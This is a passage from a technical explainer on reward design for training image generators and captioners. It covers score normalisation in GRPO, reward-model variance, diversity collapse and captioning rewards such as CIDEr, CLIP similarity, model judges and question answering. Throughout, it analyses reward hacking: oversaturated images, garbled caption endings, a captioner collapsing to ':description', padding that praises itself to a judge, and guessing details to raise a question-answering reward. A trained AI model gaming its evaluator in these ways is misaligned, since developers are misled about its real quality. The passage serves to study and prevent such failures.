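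The usual argument for the division, however, is that it evens out the contributions of different prompts and makes training steadier, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. With the division, 76% of the model's outputs had the correct format. Without it, none did, although accuracy was almost the same (29.3% without the division and 30.2% with it). The division may have helped here because it gives a small part of the reward full weight when nothing else in the group varies, which is also why it does harm elsewhere.

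With a learned reward model, removing the division seems to help. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removing it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, from 57% to 61% on a general test and from 61% to 68% on creative writing. It made little difference on mathematics problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found faster improvement and a higher peak reward without the division, although a higher training reward doesn't prove that the outputs were better. Magnifying small differences seems useful when they are reliable but harmful when they are mostly error.

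### Replacing scores with win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame the division for reward hacking in image generators and call the inflated values an illusory advantage. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a public image generator, on groups of eight images. When the evaluator was HPSv2, a version of CLIP fitted to people's preferences between images, the score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores images, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

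HPSv2's scores were closer together within each group, which fits its earlier failure, but the two evaluators also differ in other ways. The eight images for each prompt also started from the same random noise, which probably made the images more alike and their scores closer.

After training on HPSv2, the generator's score on UniGenBench, a 600-prompt test of how well images follow instructions, fell from 61.3 to 58.8. But three learned evaluators not used in training (PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score) all rated its images higher than the original model's. They may also reward vivid colour, as HPSv2 does, in which case their higher ratings are weak evidence of quality.

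Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A generator trained this way reached 69.5 on UniGenBench, compared with 63.6 for one trained on UnifiedReward's scores. A generator trained with a random 10% of the verdicts reversed still reached 67.9. With groups of eight images, the comparisons took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for scoring. With groups of sixteen, they took 22 seconds, compared with 5.

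Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the wider spread of win rates. But their method divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels that spread. Four images in a strict order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 give the same advantages. Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. If the scores are 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.800, the top image's advantage is 1.73 with scores but 1.34 with win rates. Apart from that, the method can help only if verdicts on close pairs are more reliable than small differences between separate scores.

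One of the paper's experiments supports this reading. It converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates without changing the evaluator, and the generator reached 64.3 on UniGenBench. Win rates therefore account for 0.7 of the 5.8-point gain, and the switch to a different evaluator accounts for the rest. The conversion also greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, but the evidence for this is a set of example images. All these runs kept the division, so they don't show how much of the original failure the division caused.

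Win rates within a group always average one half, so the training reward can't rise even when the policy improves, and developers need another measure to track its progress.

### Accurate evaluators that barely separate outputs

Without the division, small score differences slow training instead. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can learn very slowly from a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly. The size of an ordinary policy gradient update depends on how far apart the scores are for outputs the policy is likely to produce, so the policy hardly changes when those scores are nearly equal.

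Suppose a policy has four equally likely outputs with true quality 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a separate adjustable weight for each. Evaluator A scores them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, which ranks them perfectly. Evaluator B scores them 0, 2, 1 and 3, which puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order. With the same step size, training on B's scores initially raises true quality 80 times as fast as training on A's.

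Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain in true quality grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the reward model's scores. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly, if the inaccurate one scores a single good output far above all others. The second proof assumes a simplified policy like the one in the example, and both assume exact gradients rather than estimates from samples.

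Researchers tested this idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong public reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of outputs from that language model and from other models. A sixth proxy was perfectly accurate because it kept the gold model's rankings, but it compressed the differences between scores. Training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

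After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and at −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's outputs. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the researchers built one to have perfect accuracy but low variance, which partly explains the negative correlation. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

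A reward model with high variance also needs to be accurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, this did not lead to a larger gain in gold reward. Low variance is a problem only in training. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

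These experiments mainly used RLOO, which usually subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the spread of the scores. With that division, evaluator A would raise true quality about 25% faster than B at first, because the scale of the scores would no longer matter. But if each of A's scores also contained a random error of about 0.05, noise would make up 95% of their variance, and the division would magnify the noise along with the signal. An evaluator that barely separates outputs therefore needs very precise scores before the division can make it useful for training.

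### Gradients through the evaluator

Developers can train image generators more directly. An image evaluator is usually a neural network whose score changes smoothly with pixel colour values, so developers can calculate how a small change to each value would affect the score, then carry the calculation back through the generator to its parameters. ReFL and DRaFT both do this. A policy gradient uses only the scores of sampled images, whereas this calculation gives the change to an image that would raise its score fastest.

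Researchers use the same calculation to find adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. It works because an image has so many values to adjust. Suppose an evaluator multiplies each of the 3.1 million colour values in a 1,024-by-1,024 image by either 0.0001 or −0.0001 and adds up the results. Shifting each value up or down by 0.01 at random typically changes the score by about 0.002. Shifting each value by the same amount in the direction that raises the score adds 3.1, though the change to the image is just as faint.

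Training a generator changes parameters that affect every image, whereas an adversarial search changes a single image. Training therefore favours changes that raise the score on many prompts at once. This may be why reward hacking in image generators often produces an overall style, such as oversaturation, rather than an invisible pattern.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier hypothesis that methods using the evaluator's gradients are more prone to reward hacking. The adversarial example makes that plausible, but avoiding the gradients does not prevent reward hacking. The collapse under HPSv2 happened with GRPO, which uses only the evaluator's scores.

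In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with gradients through several evaluators. In a preliminary run, they optimised CLIP's score alone and tracked the scores of HPS, HP and ICT, which all predict human preferences.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on human choices | Change after 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
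|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the training reward) | 60.3% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.5% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The first 200 steps raised CLIP's score with almost no drop in the other scores. In the last 100 steps, CLIP's score barely rose while HP's fell sharply. ICT and HP predict human choices about equally well, yet by the end their scores conflicted on whether the images had improved. An evaluator's accuracy on existing images therefore did not determine how it would score images produced by optimisation.

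Ba and colleagues trace part of the problem to differences between prompts. A good picture of a plain white cup may never score as high for beauty as a good picture of a sunset. They argue that if training pushes both towards one global target, the cup picture can reach it only by exploiting the evaluator. But the loss function they criticise subtracts the score from the target, which is a constant and so has no effect on the gradient. The problem is instead that the method has no stopping point, so training keeps pushing the cup picture's score up after the picture has become as good as it can be.

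Their own method generates candidate images for each prompt and discards any candidate if another scores at least as well on every evaluator and better on at least one. Training then moves the generator's scores towards those of the remaining images. When some of the evaluators are weak, the method takes its candidates from the generator as it was before training, so the target scores are no higher than those its ordinary images had already reached.

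With this method, only 17.1% of images beat the original model's on all four scores, though the paper reports this as a 3.4% improvement over strong baselines. Human evaluators preferred its images nearly 80% of the time. The system also used GPT-4o to check for early signs of collapse and remove the evaluator responsible, so these results don't isolate the effect of the prompt-specific targets.

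### The same score with different amounts of damage

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method from 2023, treats each step as a decision and assigns the finished image's score to every step. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares DDPO with later methods, including their own, SGPO. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then measured the images with PickScore, which predicts human preferences; LPIPS, which measures how much images differ from one another; and FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images.

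| Model | Aesthetic score | PickScore | Diversity (LPIPS) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.646 | not given |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.601 | 95.2 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 21.31 | 0.517 | 101.4 |
| B2Diff | 6.03 | 21.09 | 0.647 | 53.3 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 21.56 | 0.653 | 49.4 |

DDPO and TDPO lost diversity while B2Diff and SGPO did not, even though every run used the same evaluator and the final scores were almost equal. The evaluator's errors alone can't explain that difference, so some of it must come from how each method turned the scores into updates.

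SGPO divides the denoising steps into three stages. In the first stage, when the image is mostly noise, it rewards the model for moving away from the starting noise. In the middle stage, it uses the evaluator's score and a bonus for exploration. In the last stage, it penalises departures from the image the original model would have produced.

When only the finished image matters, giving every step the same final score produces the right update on average, though a noisier one. Yan and colleagues' explanation that this practice encourages shortcuts is therefore doubtful. The improvement more likely comes from the extra rewards. In an ablation with PickScore as the target, the first two stages produced most of the gain in diversity, and the last stage improved the match between image and prompt.

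The comparison also favours SGPO in some ways. SGPO stopped at a slightly lower aesthetic score than every other method in the table. The table also gives no FID for the original model, which suggests that the researchers measured distance from that model's images, and SGPO's last stage directly encourages the new model to resemble them. SGPO's lead over B2Diff is small.

### Artefacts that evaluators don't penalise

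Some defects become more common during training even when the evaluator doesn't score them higher. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an image generator, separately on three evaluators. Training on HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures. The other two evaluators, an object detector and a vision-language model, checked whether the picture matched the prompt, and training on them led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Training on each of the three, and on a combination of HPS and the detector, also produced distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and bodies that merged into one another.

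The researchers then assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such artefacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and lower in 94, which is close to chance. The object detector was right in 46 pairs and wrong in 13, but scored both images equally in the other 143. An aesthetic evaluator was wrong in 118, so it may slightly favour artefacts. The best existing evaluator, ImageReward, was right in 133.

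Hong and colleagues describe the artefacts as a loophole that the generator exploits. That may be accurate for an aesthetic evaluator that favours artefacts, but a detector that gives both images the same score does not reward them. More likely, training changes the generator's parameters to make objects easier to detect, the same changes damage limbs and rackets, and nothing in the score corrects the damage. Average accuracy can't distinguish an error that training reinforces from one that it fails to prevent.

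One repair is to add a reward from a vision-language model that is asked whether a picture contains artefacts. With a prompt refined on about 200 labelled images, the model gave the clean image the higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs. Compared with training on HPS alone, training on both rewards raised realism on WISE, an image benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. Realism was 0.36 before training, so HPS alone had also improved the average by this measure, despite the artefacts.

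A video generator could also get full marks for a frozen clip of one attractive picture if the evaluator scores each frame separately, because the score then doesn't depend on movement.

### Loss of diversity

Maximising an average score does not reward varied outputs. If one output scores highest and there is no KL penalty, the best policy produces that output every time. Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse".

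Even a trivial preference in the evaluator can make a generator stop producing one kind of image. Suppose the evaluator scores oil paintings 0.71 and equally good watercolours 0.70, and the generator produces equal numbers of each. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective makes only 52% oil paintings. But GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. In a group with four of each, the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are 1 for the oil paintings and −1 for the watercolours. As watercolours become rarer, the standard deviation shrinks and dividing by it magnifies the difference further. Once every image in a group is an oil painting with the same score, the group produces no update, so training on it can't bring watercolours back.

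In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, GRPO with a learned reward model raised a language model's win rate on a general test from 33% to 57%, but the average number of distinct answers it gave to the same open-ended question fell from 5.28 to 2.08. Removing the division raised this number only to 2.28, so most of the loss had another cause, probably that training favours whichever answers score highest.

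The researchers recovered the rest by rewarding diversity directly. They multiplied each answer's score by a measure of how much its meaning differed from that of the others in its group. Without the division, the policy's win rate rose to 65% and it gave 5.49 distinct answers, compared with only 3.35 with the division. When the researchers used a cruder measure in mathematics, which counted four-word sequences found in no other answer, the policy hacked the reward in a new way by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

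Loss of diversity makes an evaluator's errors more damaging. If the evaluator misjudges one style, the error affects only some outputs while the generator uses many styles, but it affects every output once only that style remains. Loss of diversity also hides errors from developers who refit the evaluator, because new comparisons between near-identical outputs contain little information about alternatives.

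### When the discriminator and generator chase each other

In a generative adversarial network, the evaluator changes along with the generator. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of human-made and generated outputs, the best possible score for an output is

h / (h + g),

where h is how often people produce that output and g is how often the generator does. The score is one half everywhere when the two distributions match.

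Suppose people write captions in two styles equally often, while the generator uses the first style 90% of the time. The best discriminator scores the first style 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, and the second 0.83. If the generator trains against this fixed discriminator for too long, it switches entirely to the second style. The retrained discriminator then scores the second style 0.33 and the first style 1, so the generator switches back. The generator keeps collapsing onto one style, even though neither is worse. Making small generator updates and retraining the discriminator often can avoid this cycle.

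A discriminator can also become too accurate. If it recognises every generated output and scores them all close to zero, the generator has almost no differences in score to learn from. Razin and colleagues describe the same flatness in reward models. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would restore the size of the updates, but at such low scores it might mostly magnify noise.

Text makes both problems harder. Gradients can pass through an image to the generator because colours can change by small amounts, but there is no small change from one word to another. Adversarial text generators therefore mostly relied on continuous approximations to word choice or on policy gradients, often with only one score for a whole sentence. Researchers worked intensively on these systems in the late 2010s, usually starting from an imitation-trained model because adversarial training from scratch was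 too unstable. The systems often produced fluent sentences with little variety. Sampling only the more probable words from an ordinary imitation-trained model has a similar effect. Adversarial training never replaced imitation as the standard way to build a language model.

### Refitting the reward model during training

A reward model also changes during training if developers keep refitting it to new comparisons. Its target should be more stable than a discriminator's, because a good answer stays good however often the policy produces it, while a discriminator lowers its score for anything the generator produces too often.

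Refitting the reward model directly addresses distribution shift. If the reward model overrates lists and the policy learns to produce them, the next batch will contain many lists, and raters can mark the bad ones down. Raters must label new outputs in every round, unless another model supplies the labels. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that the training target is then that model's approximation of human values, and the evaluator inherits its biases and blind spots. If the labelling model is also a copy or close relative of the policy, it may miss the same errors that the policy tends to make.

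New comparisons correct only the errors that the labeller can recognise. Suppose a policy produces two kinds of bad answer. When compared with a good answer, the obvious kind is rejected by raters 95% of the time, but the subtle kind is preferred 56% of the time, as in the earlier example of raters who miss errors. With β at 0.1, one round of labelling and training would nearly eliminate the obvious kind but raise the subtle kind from 1% of answers to about 10%.

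The rate of subtle errors in later rounds depends on the reference policy. If developers keep the original one, the rate stays at about 10%, because the raters' preferences and the penalty haven't changed. If they make each round's policy the reference for the next, the rate rises to about 56% in the second round and 93% in the third. Each reward model may still fit its new comparisons perfectly, and developers could think the process is working because the errors they can see have disappeared.

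A reward model refitted only to the latest outputs may also lose the ability to detect an exploit that the policy stopped using several rounds earlier, and the policy can then return to it. Keeping earlier comparisons in the training data reduces that risk. Refitting can also change the scale of the scores. If a refitted model's scores are twice as far apart, the same β restrains the policy half as much. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this problem but magnifies small differences.

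Fresh data helps most when the evaluator's errors come from unfamiliar outputs and the labeller can judge those outputs well. It does little when the labels themselves reward the wrong thing, and repeated rounds can make the damage worse. Developers then need labels from people who have more time or access to the facts needed to check the answer.

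## Image captioning under hand-written and learned rewards

A captioner is a model that writes descriptions of images. Researchers have trained captioners on word-counting formulas, image-text similarity models, discriminators, judges and question-answering tests, so captioning shows what happens when one reward replaces another. Many captions are only a line long, which makes the damage from a flawed reward easy to see.

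### Word overlap with human captions

COCO, the standard image captioning dataset, has about 120,000 photographs with five human captions each. A captioning model first learns to imitate those captions. From 2017, researchers commonly added a stage of reinforcement learning with a score called CIDEr as the reward.

CIDEr measures how many words and phrases a caption shares with the human captions for the same photograph, known as references. It counts phrases of one to four words and gives rare ones more weight. The weight is the logarithm of the number of photographs divided by the number whose references contain the phrase. A word in the references for 1 photograph in 100 has a weight of ln 100, or 4.6, while one in the references for half of them has a weight of 0.7. The score is the cosine similarity between the weighted counts for the caption and those for each reference, averaged over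 references and phrase lengths. Published scores are this similarity multiplied by a constant, so they can exceed 100.

Self-critical training uses CIDEr as the reward and doesn't need a separate network to predict the baseline. The captioner generates one caption by taking its most probable word at each step and another by sampling. The first caption's score is the baseline. If the sampled caption scores 1.3 and the baseline is 1.1, the advantage is 0.2, and training makes the sampled caption more likely. Some later versions use the average score of several captions for the same photograph as the baseline, as GRPO does.

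Although CIDEr is a fixed formula, models trained on it learned to exploit it too. They ended some captions with fragments such as "in a of a". References often contain "in a" and "of a", so each fragment can add a little overlap. Many implementations also left the end-of-sentence marker out of the count, so a caption lost nothing by stopping in the middle of a phrase. Developers could reduce that incentive without new data by counting the marker.

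SPICE, another hand-written score, has a different weakness because it does not penalize repetition. A program extracts the objects, attributes and relations from the caption and the references, then measures how closely the two sets match. A set contains each item only once, so "a red car and a red car" gets the same score as "a red car".

*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) shows that SPICE scores can stay the same even when captions are highly repetitive. A captioner trained on CLIP similarity repeated an average of 11.8 words per caption, compared with 1.4 for one trained on CIDEr. Its CIDEr score was 3.1, against 126.8 for the other, but both scored 21.2 on SPICE. With two other image encoders, the repetitive captioner scored lower on SPICE (18.5 against 22.2, and 15.3 against 23.2), but the difference was small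 compared with the drop in CIDEr. In 2017, researchers combined SPICE and CIDEr in a reward called SPIDEr, so that each would compensate for the other's weaknesses.

CIDEr also encourages dull captions, and small corrections to its formula don't fix this. People describing a photograph tend to mention its most obvious objects, so the safest way for a caption to share phrases with five references is to mention those objects and little else. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) tested whether captions were detailed enough to pick out their own photograph from the rest of the test set. Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score from 110.3 to 124.9, but the share of captions for which the correct photograph ranked first fell from 21.8% to 20.9%. In Moratelli and colleagues' experiments, this share fell with two image encoders and rose slightly with the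 third.

### CLIP similarity as the reward

Cho and colleagues replaced the references with the photograph itself. Their reward was the CLIP similarity between image and caption,

CLIP-S = 2.5 × max(cosine similarity, 0).

A captioner was trained by imitation for 15 passes through the data, then for 25 more on each of several rewards. The last column gives the share of captions for which the captioned photograph ranked first.

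| Reward | CLIP-S | CIDEr | Own photograph ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIP-S | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIP-S | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| CLIP-S and a grammar score | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

Training on CLIP-S alone raised the average cosine similarity only from about 0.30 to 0.34, and the captions became incoherent. A caption for a photograph of parked aeroplanes began sensibly but ended with "motion position area motionn", and one for a street full of cyclists ended with "motion stance p".

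In CLIP's training, mismatched captions usually mentioned things that weren't in the image, so CLIP could learn to reject them without learning much about grammar or word order. A captioner trained to maximize CLIP's score can therefore raise its reward by adding loosely related words after the sentence should have ended.

The collapse in CIDEr exaggerates the harm, because CIDEr gives no credit for correct details that the references omit. Cho and colleagues therefore collected a second test set, FineCapEval, for which five people described each of 1,000 images in detail. Against these fuller references, the captioner trained on CLIP-S alone scored 13.9 on CIDEr, slightly better than the 12.8 of the captioner trained on CIDEr. It also used more of the words people had chosen for the background (20.8% against 13.1%), though this measure doesn't penalise irrelevant or false words.

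On the retrieval test, the CLIP-trained captions did better than the human captions, for which the correct photograph ranked first only 29.5% of the time. But a CLIP model did the ranking, so the test was not an independent check on training with CLIP. Meaningless endings alone probably don't explain the result, because a suffix that raises a caption's similarity to every photograph equally would not improve the ranking. Some of the improvement may still come from wording that a CLIP model associates with a particular photograph but that a person would find unhelpful or wrong.

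### A separate score for grammar

To repair the captions, Cho and colleagues made faulty sentences by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping and shuffling words in the human captions. They added a small network to CLIP's text encoder and trained it to tell the originals from the faulty versions. The new reward was

2 × CLIP-S + g,

where g is the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the caption is grammatical. The training on CLIP-S alone had raised CLIP-S by 0.102, which is worth 0.204 in this formula. A caption that gained that much similarity by becoming ungrammatical would lose overall if g fell by more than 0.204.

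Adding the grammar score raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0 and removed the garbled endings from the published examples. It also cut the gain in CLIP-S by about two-thirds, so much of that gain probably came from faulty text that the grammar network could detect. On FineCapEval's detailed references, CIDEr rose from 13.9 to 19.3. The original collapse therefore seems to have come partly from references that lacked detail and partly from bad captions.

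Ten annotators then compared captions for 50 images. They preferred the repaired captioner to the one trained on CIDEr in 51.0% of judgements, and the reverse in 30.8%. Against the captioner trained by imitation alone, the result was closer, at 49.0% to 41.8%. Even if all 500 judgements were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. For relations between objects, the result was almost a tie (44.6% to 44.2%). The paper describes these preferences as strong on every criterion, which overstates the comparison with imitation.

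The repaired caption for the aeroplanes was grammatical but false. It described them as parked "on a wet airport terminal". The ground was wet, as one of the references noted, but aeroplanes do not park on terminals. The caption names the right things but relates them incorrectly, and neither a grammar score nor a similarity model that is largely insensitive to word order is likely to detect that error.

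### Discriminators for captions

Another way to make captions sound human is to train the captioner against a discriminator. *CgT-GAN* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) did this with a collection of images and a separate collection of sentences, without any image-caption pairs. The captioner was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which received image information from CLIP. The discriminator, the language model RoBERTa, scored how human a sentence sounded, and a frozen CLIP model supplied a second reward for matching the image.

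The researchers tried two versions of the CLIP reward. The first was the ordinary similarity between image and caption. The second addressed the modality gap, CLIP's tendency to place images and texts in separate regions even when they match. For each image, they averaged the embeddings (CLIP's lists of numbers) of all the sentences in the collection, weighting each sentence in proportion to e^(s/τ), where s is its similarity to the image and τ is a constant. With τ at 0.01, a sentence with a similarity of 0.30 has about 148 times the weight of one at 0.25. They then rewarded captions whose embeddings were close to this average, which meant comparing text with text.

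Yu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three captioning tasks without human-made image-caption pairs. Combining the discriminator with CLIP makes sense because they miss different errors. The discriminator doesn't take the image as input, so it can give a high score to a fluent description of the wrong scene, while CLIP can give a high score to a jumble of relevant words. But both can miss some errors. "A man chasing a dog" is as natural as "a dog chasing a man", and the two may have similar CLIP scores. Pulling captions towards an average of existing sentences may also bring back some of the dullness seen in captions from models trained on CIDEr.

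Moratelli and colleagues instead trained the evaluator on flawed captions from earlier captioners. They first trained one captioner with CLIP-S as the reward and another with PAC-S, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on cleaner captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP to pick the right human caption for an image from a set that included the flawed captions that both produced, and used the resulting model, Self-Cap, as the reward for a new captioner. The table gives results with one of their image encoders.

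| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 112.4 | 1.5 |
| CIDEr | 129.0 | 1.4 |
| CLIP-S | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.1 |
| Self-Cap | 81.4 | 2.6 |

PAC-S agrees with human judgments better than CLIP-S does, and training on it damaged the captions less. The captions were still repetitive, however, and often ended in phrases such as "living room area area".

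Fine-tuning CLIP on the captioner's real failures worked better than fine-tuning it on human captions corrupted at random. The new captioner reached a CIDEr score of 81.4 with the real failures, 41.2 with the random corruptions, and 60.4 with both. Random corruption may produce errors that a captioner would seldom make, so teaching CLIP to reject them gives little protection.

But random corruption had worked much better in the grammar repair. With the same type of image encoder, the grammar-repaired captioner scored 71.0 on CIDEr, compared with 72.0 for Self-Cap, and repeated fewer words. This may be because Cho and colleagues used the corrupted sentences to train a separate grammar score, while the later experiment had to fit grammar and image content into a single similarity. In a single similarity, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other, and no one sets how much each counts.

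Self-Cap's evaluator was trained on only one round of failures, so it may miss new ones. CLIP ranked the correct photograph first for 47.1% of captions from a model trained on this evaluator, compared with 25.7% for a model trained on CIDEr. However, the researchers had built their evaluator from the same version of CLIP, so the two probably share errors.

### Two judges with opposite biases

By 2025, captioning usually meant writing a detailed description, often as training data for other models. The description could run to hundreds of words and include every number in a chart. Similarity models like CLIP were built for short texts, so researchers began using vision-language models to judge captions.

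Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, compared their own reward with two such judges. They used GRPO with a KL penalty to train the captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model from Alibaba. Each judge received the image and the caption and gave an overall score from 1 to 5 for coverage, detail and accuracy.

With UnifiedReward-2.0 as the judge, captions grew shorter throughout training until the captioner wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to the judge's training data, which included many short captions from image-generation datasets. That could explain a preference for short captions, but it does not fully explain why the judge gave a high score to text with no content. This failure looks more like the one in mathematics, where language-model judges accepted empty answers.

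When an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B was the judge, captions grew longer and filled with irrelevant text. One caption, for a bar chart of opinion among Republican voters, gave 51% for people aged 50 to 64, where the chart shows 92%. It also described younger groups as having lower percentages than older ones, while listing higher percentages for them. Two long paragraphs followed, praising the caption as "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image". A judge that reads such praise as part of the caption may treat it as evidence of quality.

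### Questions that a reader must answer from the caption

Xing and colleagues proposed a reward that measures how much a reader can learn about an image from its caption. A language model that cannot see the image reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image, and the reward is the share it answers correctly. For example, if the caption mentions a red frisbee, the model can answer a question about the frisbee's colour. Cho and colleagues mention an earlier captioning system, from 2020, that also used question-answering accuracy as a reward.

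1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger vision-language model, looks at each image and writes five questions with answers.
2. Qwen2.5-VL-3B tries each question four times with the image and four times without it. The researchers keep questions that it usually answers correctly with the image and usually gets wrong without it.
3. The captioner writes several captions for the image.
4. A 3-billion-parameter text-only model answers questions from each caption, with the options in a new random order each time.
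5. GRPO makes captions that led to more correct answers more likely.

The filter in step 2 removes questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, since those would reward any caption. Training on questions that failed the filter lowered results by about 1.1 points. Shuffling the options matters because the text-only model favours some positions. Asking four questions per caption instead of one raised the average across five tests from 47.3 to 48.4.

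The filter also limits what the captioner can learn from the reward, because it keeps only questions that the 3-billion-parameter model can usually answer from the image, and the captioner starts as that same model. Training therefore mostly gets the captioner to write down what it can already recognize. The answer key may also contain errors, and an error that the larger and smaller models share would pass the filter. The researchers call the reward objective, but models write, filter and answer the questions, and only the final comparison with the answer key is mechanical.

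The researchers evaluated the captioners with Prism, a similar procedure in which a text-only model answers questions from existing benchmarks using only the captions. The table gives the average over 11 benchmarks and the results on two of them.

| Captioner | Average | Infographics (InfoVQA) | Mathematics (WeMath) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 39.9 | 40.2 | 54.4 |
| Trained with UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4 | 33.6 | 58.2 |
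| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 | 49.3 | 54.3 |
| Trained on question answering (CapRL) | 48.3 | 64.8 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 48.3 | 60.8 | 60.2 |

Training on question answering made a 3-billion-parameter captioner perform as well as one 24 times its size. About two-thirds of the total improvement came from four benchmarks of charts, documents and infographics, where a good caption can copy down the numbers and labels. The mathematics results are less informative. The captioner trained with UnifiedReward, which had shortened its captions, beat the untrained one there, so the text-only model may answer some of these questions without much help from the caption.

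The UnifiedReward run probably ended worse than its score of 38.4 suggests. The paper includes a full paragraph that this captioner wrote about the bar chart, so the researchers seem to have tested a version from before it collapsed to ":description".

### Are judge rewards unreliable in general?

Xing and colleagues conclude that rewards from vision-language judges are "fundamentally unreliable". Their results show that both judges had serious biases, which training exploited, but don't support a claim about judges in general.

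Despite the padding, training with one of the two judges, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, improved the captioner by the researchers' own measure. The average score rose from 39.9 to 42.5, and the infographics score rose by 9 points. A later experiment with video gave a stronger result for judges. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter video captioner with a judge from the newer Qwen3-VL family. Its average rose from 41.2 to 44.7, more than half of the gain from training on question answering, which raised the average to 47.5.

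Both image judges were also small, and they were prompted for a single overall score without a list of criteria. The rival reward used questions and an answer key written by a 72-billion-parameter model. The experiment therefore compared a small judge working alone with a small reader that had a much larger model's answers. To separate the effect of the type of reward from the effect of the larger model's help, the researchers would need to use the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, or give the small judge a checklist that the large model had written for each image.

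The evaluation also favoured question answering, because Prism, like the CapRL reward, measures how well a text-only model answers questions from a caption. Training used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the text-only model, and evaluation used a fine-tuned version of it. The benchmark questions were new, so the captioner had not merely learned the answers. But if it had learned to write in a form that these models handle well, that would register as better captioning on Prism.

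A different experiment provides more independent evidence that the captions are useful. The researchers replaced the captions in two existing datasets with CapRL's, then trained new vision-language models on the original and replaced captions. The average score over 12 benchmarks rose from 56.7 to 58.7 with one dataset and from 57.1 to 59.9 with the other. The researchers did not test captions from the judge-trained captioners this way, so the result supports the question-answering reward but does not show how much worse the judges were.

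Yang and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, repeat the image results but draw a more cautious conclusion, which the evidence supports, that judge rewards can be unreliable in practice.

### Padding and guessing

Question answering is also flawed as a reward because it encourages guessing, like an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a question asks about the colour of a car. If the caption leaves the colour out, the reader cannot answer and the caption earns nothing. If the captioner guesses the colour and is right 30% of the time, it earns 0.3 on average. If no question asks about the car, a wrong guess does not lower the reward. Adding an uncertain detail can therefore raise the expected reward and rarely lowers it.

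Suppose a caption lets the reader answer three of five questions and so earns a reward of 0.6. The captioner then adds ten details, of which three are false and two happen to answer the remaining questions. The reward rises to 1.0 despite the three false details.

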